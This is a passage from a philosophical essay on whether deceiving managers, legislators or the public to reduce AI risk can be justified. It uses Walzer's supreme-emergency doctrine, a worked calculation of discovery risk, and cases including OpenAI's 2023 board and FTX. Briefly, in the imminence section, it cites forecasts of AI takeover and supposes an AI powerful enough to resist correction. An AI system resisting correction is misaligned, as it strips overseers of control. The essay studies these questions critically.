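Walzer allows the exception only when the danger is horrifying and imminent and there is no other way to avoid it. The philosopher Brian Orend rejects Walzer's justification but offers rules for people in such emergencies, which also require a reasonable probability of success. AI risk can be tested against all four conditions.

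### Stakes

Walzer ranks human extinction as the only loss worse than the death of a community, so a danger of extinction easily meets his condition about stakes. His idea may not cover a danger that nobody intends, since he had the Nazis in mind and AI companies are not trying to kill anyone.

In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, Sandin (2008) considers this problem using an imaginary epidemic. A group of poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus is emerging among them. They know nothing about it and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop a pandemic is to isolate them or force them to take drugs that sometimes kill. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine can be extended to cover a case like this, since a disease, like an army, can destroy a community.

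He doubts that the doctrine is defensible, however. Communities come and go without morality ending, and a government could follow the doctrine and save its own small community by causing many more deaths spread thinly across the world. This is a good objection to Walzer, but it has little force when everybody is in danger, because no larger group is left to suffer the harm.

Sandin's other worry applies much more directly to AI. Walzer forbids emergency measures that would cause an even worse disaster, but people in an emergency are badly placed to know whether theirs will. Before the first atomic bomb test, the scientists seriously considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, but Sandin asks what would have happened if they had made a mistake. A lie about AI would not cause disaster so directly, but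 it could make the next true warning harder to believe.

### Imminence

Forecasts of when AI might become catastrophically dangerous differ by more than a decade. In November 2026, Paul Christiano estimated about a 10% risk of an AI takeover within a year. That month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. Both are credible, and a legislator who listened to them would not know whether to prepare for next year or for 2040.

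A 10% chance of a takeover within a year would be terrifying and could justify very expensive precautions, but it is far from the overwhelming certainty that Walzer asks of a jury.

Walzer suggests a possible reply when he discusses whether a country may strike first. He rejects the rule that it must wait until an attack is imminent, and asks instead whether there is a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and will be much more dangerous if the country waits. People who fear AI could say that waiting makes it more dangerous, since nobody may be able to correct a system once it is powerful enough to resist.

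That seems like a good reason to act early. But Walzer's rule is about when to fight an aggressor, and possibly nobody at an AI company intends any harm. The rule also does not weaken the protection of bystanders, and the legislator who asks the advocate about her fears is much more like a bystander than an aggressor.

A different difficulty arises if the danger lasts for years. Walzer thought Britain's emergency was over by the summer of 1942, when Russia and the United States were both fighting Germany. The bombing continued for almost three more years, culminating in the attack on Dresden when the war was practically won, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that point. Churchill himself noted in July 1942 that Britain now had other ways of winning, but he did not want to give up the original plan.

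If AI risk counts as an emergency now, it may still count as one in 2035. An exception to the rule against lying that lasts a person's whole career is hard to distinguish from a general permission to lie. She would also have trouble knowing when to stop, because the lack of a catastrophe would not show that the danger had passed.

A long emergency also gives people time to be honest. If the catastrophe is ten years away, the advocate can spend some of those years persuading legislators openly. If it is a few months away, her law will probably come too late to prevent it. Her lie looks most useful when there is enough time to pass a law but not enough to persuade legislators honestly first, and she would need a very good forecast to know that this was her situation.

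### Last resort

Walzer is suspicious of people who say they have no alternative. He wrote that terrorists' last resort is often "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions", meaning that they have not tried everything else first.

One of Walzer's wartime examples shows how demanding this condition can be. In August 1944 French partisans at Annecy learned that the Germans had executed eighty captured partisans and were about to execute more. The partisans threatened to shoot eighty German prisoners in return. The Red Cross asked them to wait while it sought an agreement. They waited six days, heard nothing and shot the prisoners. Walzer thinks they had other options. They could have published the names of the Germans responsible and promised to try them as war criminals, or they could have raided the prisons. The raids would have been dangerous, but he thinks that if they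 had failed, the partisans could only have tried again.

In a footnote, Walzer asks why the partisans did not simply hide the prisoners and announce that they were dead. He seems to be recommending a lie, and it is easy to agree, since the lie would have saved eighty people. So deception can be the best choice left when the alternative is much worse. But the insider's alternative is to ask her managers for two more months. If they have already refused, she can still object in writing or resign, and the advocate can try a different legislator.

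Orend's rules for emergencies require people to announce publicly what they are going to do and to appeal for help. Sandin objects that this could defeat the purpose, since the farmers in his example might hide from the doctors. Announcing a lie would always defeat its purpose. This does not prove that lying in an emergency is always wrong, but a liar loses the chance to hear from someone who, knowing the plan, could suggest a better one.

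The advocate also cannot reserve an emergency exception for people who agree with her. The chapter *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* discusses whether the idea should be neutral, so that a country's enemies could use it too. The same question arises with AI. An executive might sincerely believe that the real catastrophe would be a hostile government building very powerful AI first. To avoid a delay, he could mislead legislators about the dangers of his own product and plead an emergency just as she does. The advocate may be right and the executive wrong, but a legislator dealing with both would be much better off if neither lied.

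### Likelihood of success

Even someone with no other scruples about lying should want to know whether her lie is likely to make people safer than the truth would. An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, from 5% to 4.9%. If an advocate for the law is candid, it has a 20% chance of passing. If she lies and nobody finds out, it has a 30% chance. If somebody finds out, the law fails, and legislators come to distrust warnings about AI so much that the risk rises by 0.05 percentage points.

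Candour reduces the risk, on average, by 20% of 0.1 points:

0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 points

A lie that was certain to stay secret would reduce it by 30% of 0.1 points:

0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 points

So the secret lie is better by 0.01 points. Now let *d* be the chance of discovery. The lie achieves its 0.03 points only when it stays secret, and it costs 0.05 points when it does not:

0.03 × (1 − *d*) − 0.05 × *d* = 0.03 − 0.08*d*

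This is greater than 0.02 only if *d* is less than 0.125. The advocate should therefore expect the lie to do better than candour only if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%.

High stakes alone cannot make a lie necessary, even if she is trying to prevent human extinction and thinks a 12.5% chance of embarrassment is trivial by comparison. Higher stakes multiply the harm of being caught as well as the good that the law would do. If the stakes were ten times greater, candour would be worth 0.2 points and the lie 0.3 − 0.8*d*, so the lie would still be better only if *d* was below 12.5%. Multiplying the stakes by a million would not change that threshold either.

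The stakes do affect how much a small advantage matters. When eight billion lives are at risk, an advantage of 0.01 percentage points amounts to 800,000 lives on average. If a lie really is more likely to protect people, the size of the danger can help to explain why a small advantage would outweigh a serious wrong, but it does not make the lie any more likely to protect them.

The 12.5% limit does depend on how likely candour is to get the law passed. If candour had no chance, the lie would be better whenever the chance of discovery was below 37.5%. If candour had a 25% chance instead of 20%, the limit would fall to 6.25%, and if candour did as well as the lie, no chance of discovery would be low enough to make the lie better. This helps explain why the case of the murderer at the door is so different. A householder who tells the truth has almost no hope of saving his friend, and if the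 murderer sees through a lie, the friend is hardly worse off than if the householder had been honest.

A small risk of discovery can also grow with time and with the number of people lying. If a lie has a 5% chance of coming out each year, the chance that it comes out within three years is about 14%. If seven campaigners tell the same lie in support of the same law, and each has an independent 2% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one is caught is about 13%. If discovery is as damaging as the example assumes, the advocate would do better to be honest in either case.

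No real campaigner knows these numbers, and someone who wants to lie will tend to choose ones that suit her, so Walzer's complaint about juggling the figures applies here too. But the example shows that a campaigner should ask how well candour works, how much a lie would add, and what would happen if people found out.

Orend's condition can also rule out a lie that has only slightly better odds of success than the truth. Sandin thinks a desperate person has reason to try anything, however unlikely to work, but that it would be morally unacceptable to expose the farmers to great risks to make everyone else very slightly safer. Deceiving a legislator is much less serious than forcing dangerous drugs on someone, but the legislator could still reasonably ask for a better reason than a tiny improvement in the odds.

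### The best case for concealment

The advocate has a reasonable defense. Many people still find talk of extinction strange, and if she brings it up, a legislator with only twenty minutes may not get as far as considering her proposal. She is not asking the legislator to accept anything false about accident reporting, which would be a good idea even if AI could never kill everyone. No invoice or test result would reveal her fears, and if she has never written about them, the chance of discovery could well be under 12.5%.

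She can add that her opponents may lie. If a company's lobbyist falsely tells the legislator that the company has never had a serious accident, the lobbyist could win because she stayed honest. Walzer made a similar point about politicians in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes went further and said that a person who kept promises where nobody else did would only make himself "a prey to others".

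Hobbes was describing a place where hardly anyone behaves well, and legislatures are not usually that bad. C. A. J. Coady also points out that Hobbes's argument suits duties that depend on agreement, such as keeping a contract, much better than it suits the rest of morality. If a lobbyist lies to a legislator, the advocate still has a duty to be honest with that legislator. She can also win honestly by exposing the lie, which will work much better if she has told no lies that the lobbyist can expose.

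The argument about dismissal is better, because it depends on how people actually react when campaigners tell them what they fear.

### How people respond to candour

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Some people have advised campaigners who believe this to talk about job losses or terrorism instead. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for ignoring this advice. First, people are good at noticing when someone is being manipulative, partly because arguments that a speaker thinks are secondary tend to sound slightly off. Second, people respond better to candour than campaigners expect. Third, measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.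 Fourth, there may not be time to move people gradually from familiar problems to the threat of extinction.

Soares has been talking to elected officials since 2023. He describes dinners at which people "concerned about AI" misjudged their audience. To avoid sounding alarmist, they brought up terrorists using AI, but a sitting official replied that he was more worried about AI that could improve itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps within three years.

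Soares's account is useful evidence, but he has an interest in believing that his approach works. The officials who agree to dinner with him may also be unusually open-minded, and he admits that he has no expertise in politicking. His point about measures that miss the real danger applies more to his own aim than to the advocate's. Nobody will stop the development of superintelligence without knowing why they should, but a legislator can vote for accident reporting without thinking about extinction.

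John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book even though he said he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction. He praised its proposals for guardrails and said there was no better time to take precautions. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so this is hardly a fair sample. But for advocates who fear sounding like cranks, it does show that a listener can doubt the prediction and still take the policy seriously.

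The British campaign group ControlAI has been candid with many more legislators. It briefs them on the risk of extinction and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had backed its campaign. This makes it difficult to claim that legislators will not listen to people who mention extinction. It does not show that candour works better than concealment, because nobody compared these legislators with similar ones who heard only about milder dangers.

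Their support has not yet produced the rules. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office in November 2026, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction and called for an international agreement on human control. But he indicated that agreeing international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A head of government can now say publicly much of what the advocate was afraid to admit, but the law she wants may still have to wait.

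The public is worried too. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold that view and only 8% think development is too slow. People who tell a pollster they are concerned may not care enough to change their vote, and legislators may be less worried than voters. Still, an American campaigner who admits to fearing extinction is admitting to a worry that most of the public shares to some degree.

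This evidence suggests that candour is more likely to work than the advocate assumed, though nobody can say whether the chance is 20%, 25% or something else. If so, she would also gain less by lying, since she has less reason to expect that the truth will get her thrown out. We can infer little from it about the insider, whose managers may be much harder to persuade than a legislator. It also doesn't show that the directors' group would do as well if everyone knew who paid for it.

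### Working to make the lie unnecessary

Coady thinks stories about dirty hands usually take the agent's circumstances too much for granted. In a typical story, a leader must torture a prisoner or let bombs go off, and nobody asks how he came to have only those choices or whether his successor will face them too. Coady prefers to think about what he calls extrication, in which someone has to get out of a bad situation she inherited or helped create.

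Coady's example is a politician who takes over an unjust war and wants to end it. Leaving at once might endanger innocent people or be politically impossible, so she may have to continue the war for a while to end it properly. But she must really be trying to end it, and afterwards she should change whatever led to it, for example by dismissing belligerent officials or reconsidering the alliances that helped cause it. If she makes no such effort, Coady says, her appeal to necessity "should ring hollow".

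If the insider did have to lie to get enough time for a test, she should then press for a rule that lets safety testers delay a release openly, so that the next tester can ask for more time. The directors should help other campaigners get a hearing without having to hide their donors. The advocate would have to make it easier for people to tell legislators that they fear extinction, which she could hardly do while denying her own fear to legislators.

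## What happened in cases of concealment and deception around AI risk

Four real episodes come close to the imaginary cases of the insider, the directors and the advocate. In 2023 OpenAI's board secretly prepared to dismiss its chief executive. Sam Bankman-Fried stole from the customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, while paying for AI safety work. A foundation worried about AI funded the salaries of advisers in Congress. In 2026 a writer urged OpenAI's employees to keep their jobs and do them badly.

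People sometimes call all four deception, which is unfair to some of the people involved. A board that discusses a chief executive's dismissal in private is keeping a confidence, and most chief executives know that boards do this. If the chief executive asked a director whether his job was safe and she said yes, she would be lying. Undisclosed influence means hiding who is behind a message when the audience would judge it differently if they knew. The invented foundation does this with its citizens' group, and it can be legal.

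Fraud is narrower, because it involves lying to get money or property. In *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, Molly White quotes *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that a person commits fraud if he uses a material misstatement to trick someone into a contract that requires handing over money, even if he doesn't want the victim to end up poorer.

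### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive without warning him. They also removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, did much of the preparation for Altman's removal. He testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that he had been considering the removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the request of the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman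 would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Toner gave much the same reason in a podcast interview described in *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*. She said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done "everything in his power to undermine the board".

The directors said they wanted a chief executive they could believe. Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied. By her account, the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The ChatGPT example can be read more charitably, because OpenAI staff reportedly thought of it as a minor research preview, and the model behind it had been available to developers for months.

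Altman denies the general charge. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he said he was "not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed what he had written in the memo, and that Toner testified by video to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

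The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Whether Altman lied to his board was a side issue in the case. There is sworn testimony that he did and a sworn denial, but no court has found that he deceived anyone.

The directors clearly meant to hide their plans from Altman. But neither the testimony described here nor the later review shows that any of them told him anything false about those plans, and a board is entitled to discuss a chief executive without inviting him. Their secrecy therefore looks much more like confidentiality than like the insider's false estimate.

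It is also doubtful that they acted to reduce the risk from AI. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm interviewed dozens of people, read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the decision resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Many people remember the episode as a fight over AI safety, so this finding is surprising. But loss of trust and safety are not entirely separate concerns, because a board that cannot believe what its chief executive tells it about safety checks has a safety problem, even if its members are mainly upset about being misled.

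The directors could have acted more openly by hiring outside lawyers before the dismissal and putting the allegations to Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm their successors hired, found that they acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer. Toner would reply that an open inquiry would have ended with Altman removing the directors. This is plausible, given what happened next. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever signed a letter calling for his return, and later said he had done it to save the company. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

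These events suggest that the directors were right about how much power Altman had, but that secrecy did not help them much, since they surprised him and still lost.

Secrecy probably weakened their case too. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. His memo said that Altman had been pushed out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had also expected OpenAI's employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. A few conversations might have corrected that, but Altman could have heard about any of them.

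WilmerHale later found that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for removing Altman, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, told reporters that his predecessors had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. If the hotline works, people with complaints like Sutskever's will have an alternative to the disappearing email he used.

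### Bankman-Fried's fraud

Bankman-Fried, by contrast, clearly deceived people. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that he had misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' deposits and defrauded FTX investors of more than $1.7 billion. He had told customers that their money was safe while his trading firm, Alameda Research, was spending it.

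Sam Bankman-Fried went on lying in court. Molly White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* lists three statements that Judge Kaplan found to be perjury, and Kaplan said there were others. One of the three was Bankman-Fried's claim that he did not know until the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits.

Some of Bankman-Fried's money went to people working on AI risk. His charitable foundation started the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and by June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Only part of this was for AI. Scott Nover reports that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, received $6.5 million from Bankman-Fried. Alameda separately bought $500 million of shares in Anthropic. It is hard to say which of these dollars belonged to customers,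 but Bankman-Fried could hardly have given so much without using their deposits.

People who knew Bankman-Fried disagree with Judge Kaplan about why he committed fraud. His mother, Barbara Fried, wrote to the court that utilitarianism had influenced his life and his decision to start the exchange (Fortune, 2024). His lawyer described an awkward man who thought about everything in probabilities and did not care about possessions. Kaplan rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had meant to act altruistically and said he wanted political influence (Fortune, 2024). Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried's lobbying for cryptocurrency regulation was an act. There was good evidence for this, since Bankman-Fried had told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of good regulation was "just PR".

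Both accounts could be partly true. A person can want power and sincerely believe they would use it to help everyone, which is what Yudkowsky means by corrupted hardware. But Bankman-Fried denies stealing, so he should not be presented as someone who admitted to stealing for the sake of humanity. He pleaded not guilty and has maintained that FTX was solvent but ran short of cash when too many customers withdrew their money at once. The main mistake he spoke of at his sentencing was putting the company into bankruptcy.

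Bankman-Fried says that he did nothing terrible, so his case does not show how a person with dirty hands behaves. Walzer's politician admits to a terrible act that he says he had to commit.

His case does show what can go wrong when someone treats deception as a bet. Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had been "betting on expected value", weighing the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The advocate's calculation about discovery has the same form. She can use it to estimate whether a lie is likely to be worth the risk, but it leaves out whether the people exposed to the loss ever agreed to the bet. FTX's customers thought they were depositing money at an exchange, and many of them had never heard of the causes it was paying for. The defence portrayed Bankman-Fried as a man guided by mathematics, and the prosecutor concluded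 from this that he would do it again if the numbers came out right.

Bankman-Fried had honest alternatives at every stage. He could have given away his own profits and left customers' deposits alone, or asked customers whether Alameda could borrow their money. Most would surely have refused, which is a good reason to think he had no right to take it. When Alameda could not repay its loans in June 2022 without borrowing from FTX, he could have admitted it. FTX might have failed five months earlier, and the charitable grants would have stopped, but people who deposited money that summer would have kept it.

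The shares in Anthropic later rose so much in value that selling them contributed substantially to repaying FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried's defence had argued that nobody lost anything. Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not deserve a discount on his sentence for paying people back out of his winnings. White reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and held that any later rise in the value of what Bankman-Fried bought was irrelevant to whether he had committed fraud. Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon days before the ruling.

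Judges decide what the law forbids rather than whether someone has dirty hands, but their reasoning resembles Walzer's answer to the view that a good outcome removes the guilt. Bankman-Fried's customers would still have had a complaint even if one of his grants had prevented a catastrophe.

The people who had taken Sam Bankman-Fried's money in good faith deceived nobody but had to deal with the consequences. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. FTX's new managers looked into recovering the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million. One recipient of $33,000 argued in *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, published on Aceso Under Glass, that grantees had a strong obligation to give up whatever they had not spent, if they could do so without great hardship.

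### Who pays for advice about AI

In a less dramatic parallel to the directors' secret funding, Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. The foundation's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

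Critics thought that a funder with strong views about AI should not pay people who helped write the rules for it. They worried that the fellows would steer legislators towards remote dangers and away from present ones, such as discrimination by automated systems. Horizon replied that it chose fellows for their expertise and did not tell them what to recommend.

People can reasonably argue about this arrangement, but it was not secret. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to Horizon in a public database, and a congressional office that takes on an outside fellow knows that someone else pays her. A voter, or a legislator from another office who talked to her, might not have known where her salary came from. She could easily fix this by mentioning her funder when she gives advice.

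Politico reported later in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to pay for a similar programme, which placed AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The companies had a more obvious financial interest in AI laws than Open Philanthropy did. Anyone who objects to one programme because of who pays for it should probably object to both.

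Both sides now also put far larger sums into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. It favours a single, light set of national rules for AI, and started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. On the other side, Public First Action campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the group $20 million.

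A super PAC has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the public may not see the names until after the committee has spent the money. Public First Action, by contrast, is a nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future also has such a nonprofit, called Build American AI. If one of these nonprofits gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but often not the nonprofit's own donors. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million because Anthropic announced it.

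American law lets donors on either side of the argument stay anonymous if they give through the right kind of organisation. Whether this undisclosed influence deceives anyone depends on what the organisation says about itself. Legislators can still suspect the worst of a group that openly declines to name its donors. But if a group funded by one foundation calls itself a movement of ordinary citizens, it deceives them, though its directors may obey every disclosure rule.

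### A call to do bad work

The closest real parallel to the insider is a proposal that, as far as anyone knows, nobody carried out. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military after Anthropic had refused terms it considered unethical. While others were telling OpenAI's employees that they had a duty to resign, a post on an online forum popular with people worried about AI said they only had a duty to stop doing good work. It suggested that they overlook bugs, pretend to review code and devote themselves to office politics. If OpenAI eventually fired them, the post said, they could easily find other jobs.

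The post gave several reasons, including AI-generated scams, the military contract and the likelihood that everyone would lose a race to build powerful AI. It also accused OpenAI's leaders of lying about how their contract compared with the one Anthropic had wanted, but did not prove this. Altman had said publicly that he hoped the government would offer Anthropic the same terms.

Many of the replies were hostile, though hardly any defended OpenAI. One person who had protested outside its offices and thought it was risking human extinction called the proposal dishonourable and said that employees who had lost faith in the company should quit. He thought every agreement carries an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other party. Another would have considered taking a job at OpenAI with the intention of doing it badly, but would turn against an employer he had joined in good faith only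 if the fate of the world was at stake and the case was much more certain. He thought that if people learned he had done it once, everyone he dealt with would have to wonder whether he would do the same to them.

The post's defenders had some good arguments. They said that an employee agrees to do certain work, not to share the chief executive's opinions. OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity, and if its leaders had abandoned that mission, they had betrayed the staff's trust first. The author compared this to a repeated game in which it makes no sense to keep cooperating with someone who keeps cheating. Someone replied that each side in such a game usually feels that the other cheated first.

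One useful suggestion was to distinguish sabotage from working to rule, in which employees do exactly what their contracts require. Workers who do this openly put pressure on an employer without misleading it. But if someone only pretends to review code, a colleague may rely on the review and release something dangerous, which should especially worry people who want AI to be safe.

It is also unclear whether bad work would have made anyone safer. Several people said that if OpenAI fell behind, a less careful company might take its place. Another replied that a weaker OpenAI would put less pressure on its rivals to hurry. Both sides were mostly guessing, and an employee deciding whether to ignore a bug would know little more than they did.

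The post was also public, so managers who read it might stop believing an honest safety tester who really needed three months.

The author stood by the main point but admitted writing the post quickly and offered to replace it with a better one. Nothing else needed repair unless some employees had followed the advice, and they would have had good reason to keep that to themselves.

### The lies nobody has found

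None of these episodes is a proven case of someone deceiving others to reduce the risk from AI. OpenAI's directors kept a secret, but they may not have lied, and the official review found that safety concerns did not motivate them. Bankman-Fried lied, but a judge rejected the claim that he did it for others. Open Philanthropy published its grants. The post recommended deception, but nobody is known to have tried it.

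The four known episodes don't show that safety-motivated deception is rare, because the public learned of them only when something went wrong or somebody spoke openly. If the insider tells her managers that a test needs three months, they believe her, and the release goes smoothly, nobody will write a news story about it. FTX ran out of money. The directors lost their fight with Altman, and Sutskever then had to answer questions under oath in Musk's lawsuit. If FTX had survived until its shares in Anthropic became valuable, Bankman-Fried might have quietly replaced the deposits, and some people would now be praising his generosity.

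For the same reason, it is hard to learn from known cases how often deception works. Suppose 100 campaigners lie to legislators about their fears. Legislators catch ten of them, and those ten fail to get their bills passed. Of the 90 whose lies stay secret, 60 succeed. An outsider would see ten lies, all of them failures, and might conclude that lying never works, although it worked 60% of the time. If only five of the 90 had succeeded, the outsider would see the same ten failures.

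Cases where honesty worked are also hard to see. When a manager agrees to a tester's request for two more months, the public usually doesn't hear about it. The lies and honest warnings that made the news are both unrepresentative samples, so comparing them is unlikely to show which approach works better.

Known cases can help an advocate estimate how much harm discovery would do, but they are very little help in estimating how likely discovery is. They suggest that the damage can spread well beyond the person who lied, as it did to the charities that had to worry about returning FTX's money.

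Lies that stay secret can also do harm that nobody traces back to them. If the insider's false estimate left her company without the staff for a useful safety project and the company cancelled it, her managers would blame the schedule. She might never hear about the project, and would go on believing that the company had lost only two months because of her lie.

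## What a person who told a necessary lie would owe

Suppose the insider's lie prevented a disaster. Her managers would have refused an honest request for more time. In the third month of testing, a colleague found a dangerous fault, and the managers fixed it before they released the model. Kai Nielsen would say that the insider has nothing to make up for. Walzer would say that she chose rightly but still wronged her managers, and someone who wrongs others normally has to do something about it. Philosophers who agree with Walzer on this disagree about whether she should suffer, confess, compensate for the damage or accept a punishment.

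### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compares three answers, and the first is Machiavelli's. Machiavelli thought that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic has to do terrible things. Like Romulus he must murder his brother, and like Numa he must lie to the people. If he does these things well, he wins power and glory. Machiavelli wrote that "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer thinks he meant only that other people decide the result was worth it, or forget the crimes when they praise the success. Many readers take the line to mean that success makes the deceit innocent, but Walzer objects that nobody would then need Machiavelli to teach him how not to be good. Machiavelli names no penalty for a ruler who succeeds and never describes what such a ruler feels. Walzer guesses that he enjoys his glory.

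The German sociologist Max Weber thought that politics depends on violence, and that a politician who uses violence to do good gives up his soul. The politician knows this, chooses politics anyway and suffers greatly for the rest of his life, but only in private. Walzer wants politicians to have some such inner life, but he objects that Weber's politician "himself fixes the price he pays". When a man lies, sends others to their deaths and tells everyone how much it hurts him, we suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, and Walzer says that we are often wrong but not always. If the advocate lost sleep for a month over what she told the legislator, the legislator would get nothing from it and would have only her word that it had happened.

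Walzer also thinks the suffering should eventually end, since nobody wants to be governed by people who have lost their souls. He prefers what he calls the Catholic view, in which a person who commits a definite crime and undergoes a definite penalty then has clean, or nearly clean, hands again. In the fourth century, the bishop Basil the Great suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should perhaps stay away from communion for three years, even though the Church did not count such killing as murder.

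Walzer's modern example of this view is Camus's play *The Just Assassins*. One of its terrorists says they consent to being criminals, but nobody can reproach them. Their execution completes what they set out to do, and they die happy. Walzer finds this extreme. Camus wrote that anyone who goes beyond the limits of political action must "at least" accept death, and Walzer asks what more Camus could have meant.

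But Walzer sees a sensible idea behind the exaggeration, which he explains by comparing the assassins with people who practise civil disobedience. Both break a rule because they believe they should, and take responsibility by accepting a punishment. The state punishes a protester who breaks the law for moral reasons, but hardly anyone punishes a politician who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. If someone did, Walzer says, we could honour the politician for the good he had done and punish him for the bad, and dirty hands would no longer be a problem. Walzer can think of no authority to do this except a priest hearing confession.

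Walzer still prefers Camus's view to Machiavelli's and Weber's, because people who try to imagine a fitting penalty have to look closely at the wrong. In Machiavelli's account, only prudence limits what a ruler will do, while the only limit on Weber's politician is how much he can bear to suffer.

The comparison with civil disobedience fits the insider better than it fits a politician in one way, because her managers can discipline or dismiss her. It fits her less well in another, because a protester who blocks a road is still there when the police arrive, while a successful lie goes undetected. The insider therefore cannot accept a penalty until she has told someone what she did.

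### Regret, guilt and tragic remorse

Philosophers have used at least six names for what a person with dirty hands should feel. Tillyris lists anguish, guilt, regret, disquiet, remorse and tragic remorse, and connects the demand that such a person suffer with what the historian Tony Judt called a "cult of contrition".

Anyone who hears that a lorry has killed a child can feel regret. The driver, even if he drove perfectly, will feel something else, because he hit the child. Bernard Williams called this agent-regret. People can feel it only about their own actions, including unintended ones. Guilt and remorse, by contrast, are about having done wrong, and a remorseful person ordinarily thinks she should have acted differently.

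De Wijze (2005), in *Tragic-Remorse*, argues that people with dirty hands should feel something distinct from regret, agent-regret and ordinary remorse. None of those three fits the insider who lied. If she merely regretted the lie, she would be treating it as something she didn't cause. If she felt agent-regret, she would be treating it as an accident, though she chose the number carefully. If she felt ordinary remorse, she would wish she had told the truth, and she doesn't. She can feel tragic remorse and still believe she had to lie. According to de Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, tragic remorse can even include some pride.

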